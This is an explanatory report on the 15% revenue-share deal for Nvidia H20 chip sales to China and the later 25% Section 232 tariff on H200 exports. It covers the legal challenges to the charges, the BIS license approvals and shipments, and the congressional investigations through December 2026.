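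There is a respectable case for selling the H20 despite some risk, but the 15% payment is much harder to justify on those grounds. In an invented example, officials estimate that a $1 billion batch of chips carries a security cost of $300 million and brings the United States $250 million in benefits, including Nvidia's profit. On these figures, they should refuse the sale. If Nvidia pays the 15%, or $150 million, out of its profit, the country as a whole gains nothing, because the officials have already counted that money. Raising the benefits to $400 million to justify the sale would count it twice. The payment brings in new money only if Nvidia passes it on to Chinese buyers. Higher prices would then push some of them toward Huawei, which is what the sales were supposed to prevent.

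On the same podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace left open the possibility that some sum would make the sale worthwhile, but he thought it would have to be far more than the few hundred million dollars he expected the government to receive. His estimate of about $600 million was too low by his own figures, since 15% of the roughly $15 billion in lost H20 sales he cited would be more than $2 billion. Whether even that would be enough depends on how one values the computing power, and he expected the answer to depend on how important AI became over the next three to five years.

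A defender could instead argue that the public should, in fairness, get something back because Nvidia would earn the profit while the public bore the risk. Trump and his allies made a version of this argument when they said that American companies' success abroad should also benefit the government. This is a reasonable argument for a tax, though a tax raises the constitutional objections. It is a poor argument for a fee based on risk, because the same 15% would apply whether the buyer was a video-game company or had possible military connections. Bessent also did not propose spending the money on inspections or enforcement, which could have reduced the risk.

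Harrell suggested conditions that would reduce the risk, such as selling only older or weaker chips, or carefully limiting who could use them. Egan proposed renting out the chips instead of selling them. American cloud companies would keep the chips and let Chinese customers use them remotely, up to a limit, and could cut off access if relations worsened. She thought the government could still raise revenue that way, but conceded that both China and Nvidia would be less happy with the arrangement.

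## How the 15% deal led to a 25% charge on stronger chips

Administration officials began talking about extending the 15% deal almost as soon as Trump announced it. On August 12, 2025, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said it covered two companies for now but could "expand in the future to other companies". Export Compliance Daily's *White House* also quotes her as saying the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics. In his Bloomberg TV interview the next day, Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and said it could spread to other industries over time.

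The export charge spread to stronger AI chips, but by December 2026 no comparable charge on another industry's export licenses had come to light. All the documented charges concerned chips from Nvidia and AMD.

In August 2025, Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, predicted that China would push for looser controls on other products now that Washington had made one control part of trade talks. Within four months, the United States allowed sales of a better chip to China, although there is no direct evidence that Chinese demands were the reason.

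### The H200 negotiation

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25%. He said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Five months earlier, Lutnick had defended H20 sales by saying the United States did not sell China its best or second-best chips.

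Huang described the bargaining in his House testimony of December 1, 2026. Cameron reports that, according to Huang, Trump "started at 50 percent". Huang said he thought this was too high and suggested 15%, then accepted when Trump decided on 25%. These talks were separate from those over the H20.

Huang's counteroffer matched the H20 rate, so a charge that Nvidia never paid had apparently become a reference point for the next one.

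Huang had good commercial reasons to accept 25%. He called the chance to sell in China "a big gift" and estimated that the market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. If Nvidia won all of it, a 25% share would cost $25 billion a year and leave the company $75 billion in revenue it could not otherwise earn. He also testified that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same 25% on its more advanced Blackwell chips.

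### A tariff on the way to China

The government put the H200 arrangement into law through two documents in January 2026. BIS issued a rule that changed how it reviews license applications, and Trump signed a proclamation that imposed a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Section 232 lets the president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security. Both measures took effect on January 15. For an H200 made in Taiwan, they work together as follows:

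1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a license and certifies that the sale meets the rule's conditions.
2. The chips enter the United States, and the importer pays a tariff of 25% of their value.
3. An independent American laboratory tests the chips, or a representative sample of them, to confirm their specifications.
4. If BIS has approved the license, the chips leave for China, where customs officials decide whether to let them in.

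The arrangement depends on a rule, noted by the law firm Covington (2026), that BIS judges applications case by case only if the chips are exported from the United States. Shipments from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has little prospect of sending H200s straight from Taiwan to China. The laboratory test alone would require only a sample of the chips to enter the United States. Because of the export rule, the whole shipment must enter, and every chip is subject to the tariff.

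The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The tariff has similar but not identical limits. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, finds that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both measures. Other chips, including the H100, qualify for the easier license review without owing the tariff. Egan and Sanders assumed the administration would approve only chips that brought in money.

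BIS also capped the total computing power of each chip model that an exporter could send to China under the license at half of what it had shipped of that model for use in the United States. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, so the cap would allow about 850,000 to go to China. Adding the MI325X brought the total to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice CNAS's estimate of Chinese production for 2026. The production estimate was the average of two quite different forecasts, so the comparison is rough.

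The applicant must also certify that American customers will not face delays and that the exports will not use up factory capacity needed to supply those customers. CNAS doubted that anyone could credibly promise this. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process as the newer Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said its most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand.

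Other conditions bar military users and companies on the Entity List from receiving the chips or using them remotely through a cloud service. Buyers that rent out computing power must screen their customers, and the exporter must tell BIS about intended remote users from China and several other countries. CNAS considered these safeguards almost unenforceable because Chinese companies can pass the chips on once they arrive, and Chinese law requires those companies to assist the military and security services. CNAS suggested building location checks into the chips but acknowledged that these would not stop remote use.

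### What the tariff fixed and what remains doubtful

Unlike the 15% deal, the 25% charge has a legal text. The proclamation sets the rate, the starting date and the chips covered, and customs officers collect the money. An importer therefore cannot decline to pay the way Nvidia declined to pay the 15%.

Section 232 is also a stronger legal basis than an announcement to reporters. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the president's power under Section 232 to "adjust the imports" of a product includes charging money. In February 2026 the Court contrasted Section 232 with a law on economic emergencies, which it ruled did not authorize tariffs. Because the money is collected on import, the charge is formally neither a license fee nor an export tax, which gives the government an answer to ECRA's ban on license fees and to the Export Clause.

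The Congressional Research Service doubts that this settles any of the three questions. It first questions whether the tariff adjusts imports. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, and lets the commerce secretary add further exemptions, so it is unclear whether the tariff applies to any chip that stays in the country. Chips bound for China would probably not enter the United States without the BIS rule, so the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" instead of the reverse.

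The commerce secretary's findings do not obviously support the tariff. According to the proclamation, the secretary found that the United States made too few chips and depended on foreign suppliers. A tariff on chips that enter the country for testing and then leave does little to address either problem. The Service also notes that the secretary's report came four months after the government first announced the arrangement and was still not public in March 2026.

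Defenders can reply that the tariff gives companies a reason to make chips in the United States, because an American-made H200 could be sold to China without it. They can also say that some chips imported for domestic use might fall outside the exemptions and be subject to the tariff. Either case would separate the tariff from the export license, and customs records could show whether either has happened. If companies have paid the tariff only on chips bound for China, and no American-made chips have gone there, then the chips subject to the tariff and the chips exported to China are the same in practice.

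ECRA's ban on fees "in connection with" a license application raises the same problem. The phrase could cover a fee imposed under another statute, and the Service found no court decision interpreting it. Opponents can point out that the government issued the two measures a day apart to carry out one announcement. Since December 2026 they can also cite Huang's testimony that he and Trump bargained over the percentage as payment for permission to sell in China. A tariff meant only to reduce dependence on foreign chips would not need the exporter's agreement on the rate.

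Routing the chips through the United States lets the government call the 25% charge an import duty, but it also removes the argument, available for the H20 under the Export Clause, that the chips never left an American state. A duty on chips that enter the country only to be re-exported also looks much like a tax on goods in the course of export, which the Supreme Court rejected in *IBM*. The charge would probably fail the user-fee test for the same reason as the 15%, and the Service says the administration does not seem to have called it a user fee.

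Courts have traditionally given presidents some deference on tariffs, so the government could still win. The Section 232 and Export Clause arguments both depend on a judge looking past the form of the charge to its purpose. The ECRA argument depends less on this because the statute's phrase "in connection with" already covers more than the fee's formal label.

An importer could sue to recover the tariff, unlike payments under the 15% deal, but Nvidia and AMD might lose their licenses if they won. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, arguing that ECRA forbids the payments. They asked only for access to company records, so the case would not by itself decide whether the charge is lawful.

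### Licenses, shipments and receipts

In November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under ECRA to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the request.

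Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, well within CNAS's estimate of the cap. The other 300,000 or so probably include models besides the MI325X, perhaps the MI308. CNAS estimated that AMD had sold MI325Xs equal to only 97,000 H200s in all, and the cap would allow exports of less than half that. The 25% charge therefore may not apply to every approved chip.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to the Reuters report *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). All four are on a Pentagon list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said it was "astonishing" that such companies accounted for over 30% of the chips sent to China. They did account for that share of the approved chips, but most of the chips had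 not been sent. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The Commerce Department said its January rule had added significant security requirements.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the released records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were "very few".

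The Chinese government was an important reason for the delay. In January, just as the American rule took effect, Chinese customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies not to buy the chips "unless necessary", while discussing exceptions for universities and research. Beijing did not publish a formal ban. CNAS argued that this ambiguity gave China leverage before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in April, and helped Huawei by keeping buyers uncertain about American supplies. It also let officials admit some chips later without repealing anything.

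Reuters later reported, citing unnamed sources, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. BIS had approved about 15 times that number for Tencent alone.

Nvidia's revenue followed the same pattern. In the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, its first H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-center revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. That is less than $890 million. H200 sales to China rose to about $2.4 billion in the next quarter, far more than Nvidia ever earned from the licensed H20s, but only about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue.

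On November 17 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive as well as its finance chief, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Hopper is the chip family that includes the H200 and the H20. Two days later Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it had stopped shipping H200s to China "despite receiving some licenses". These statements do not show whether American officials, Chinese officials or Nvidia ended the sales.

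The government's receipts have to be estimated. If the tariff applied to the full price that Chinese customers paid, the government would collect $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales, plus less than $223 million on the previous quarter's sales. But a tariff applies to the customs value of goods, which can be lower than the final sale price. American customs law normally starts from the price in a sale for export to the United States, and a Chinese company's purchase is a sale for export to China, so the relevant price might instead be what Nvidia paid its manufacturers.

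If, hypothetically, the customs value were half the final price, the government would receive $300 million from the $2.4 billion of sales. That is 12.5% of that revenue, less than the 15% it had sought on the H20. A reasonable estimate for that quarter is therefore a few hundred million dollars, with $600 million as the likely upper end. AMD's payments would add to this, as would the tariff on any Nvidia chips that entered the United States but never went on to China.

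### Congress's response

The main bill against the arrangement is H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Congressional Research Service says it would generally forbid licenses for certain chips to China and other "countries of concern" unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution. At present a license stands unless Congress acts to stop it, but under the bill, opponents could block a sale by preventing a vote.

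The arrangement came under closer scrutiny in the autumn of 2026, after press reports that US intelligence officials had identified a Chinese executive close to Huang as an intelligence asset. On November 12 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, and Richard Neal, his counterpart on the House Ways and Means Committee, wrote to Lutnick to open an investigation. They described the 25% charge as an apparent "unconstitutional export tax" and told him to preserve records on the tariff and Nvidia's licenses. They also wrote that BIS had approved buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If so, the front-company problem CNAS warned of in January had appeared within the year.

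Wyden sent another letter on December 2, this time to Huang and with Senator Elizabeth Warren, about allegations that restricted chips reached China through Singapore (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation, bought nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips between March 2024 and June 2025. If a fifth of those chips by value went to China, which nobody has established, they would equal the H200's best quarter of licensed sales there. Smuggled chips would bypass both the license review and the 25% charge. Wyden and Warren signed as incoming committee chairs, and those positions will give them more power to pursue answers.

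Mast and Moolenaar are leading the House inquiry for which Huang and Teter testified. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 times Huang said he did not recall something. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the testimony showed the need for documents and for evidence from administration officials.

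In early December 2026, Trump said he had thought about taking an ownership stake in Nvidia, which would give the government another way to profit from the company. The Congressional Research Service had suggested in March that Congress could decide how much the prospect of revenue or ownership should influence export decisions. On December 4, Mast and Moolenaar were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. If H.R. 6875 does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
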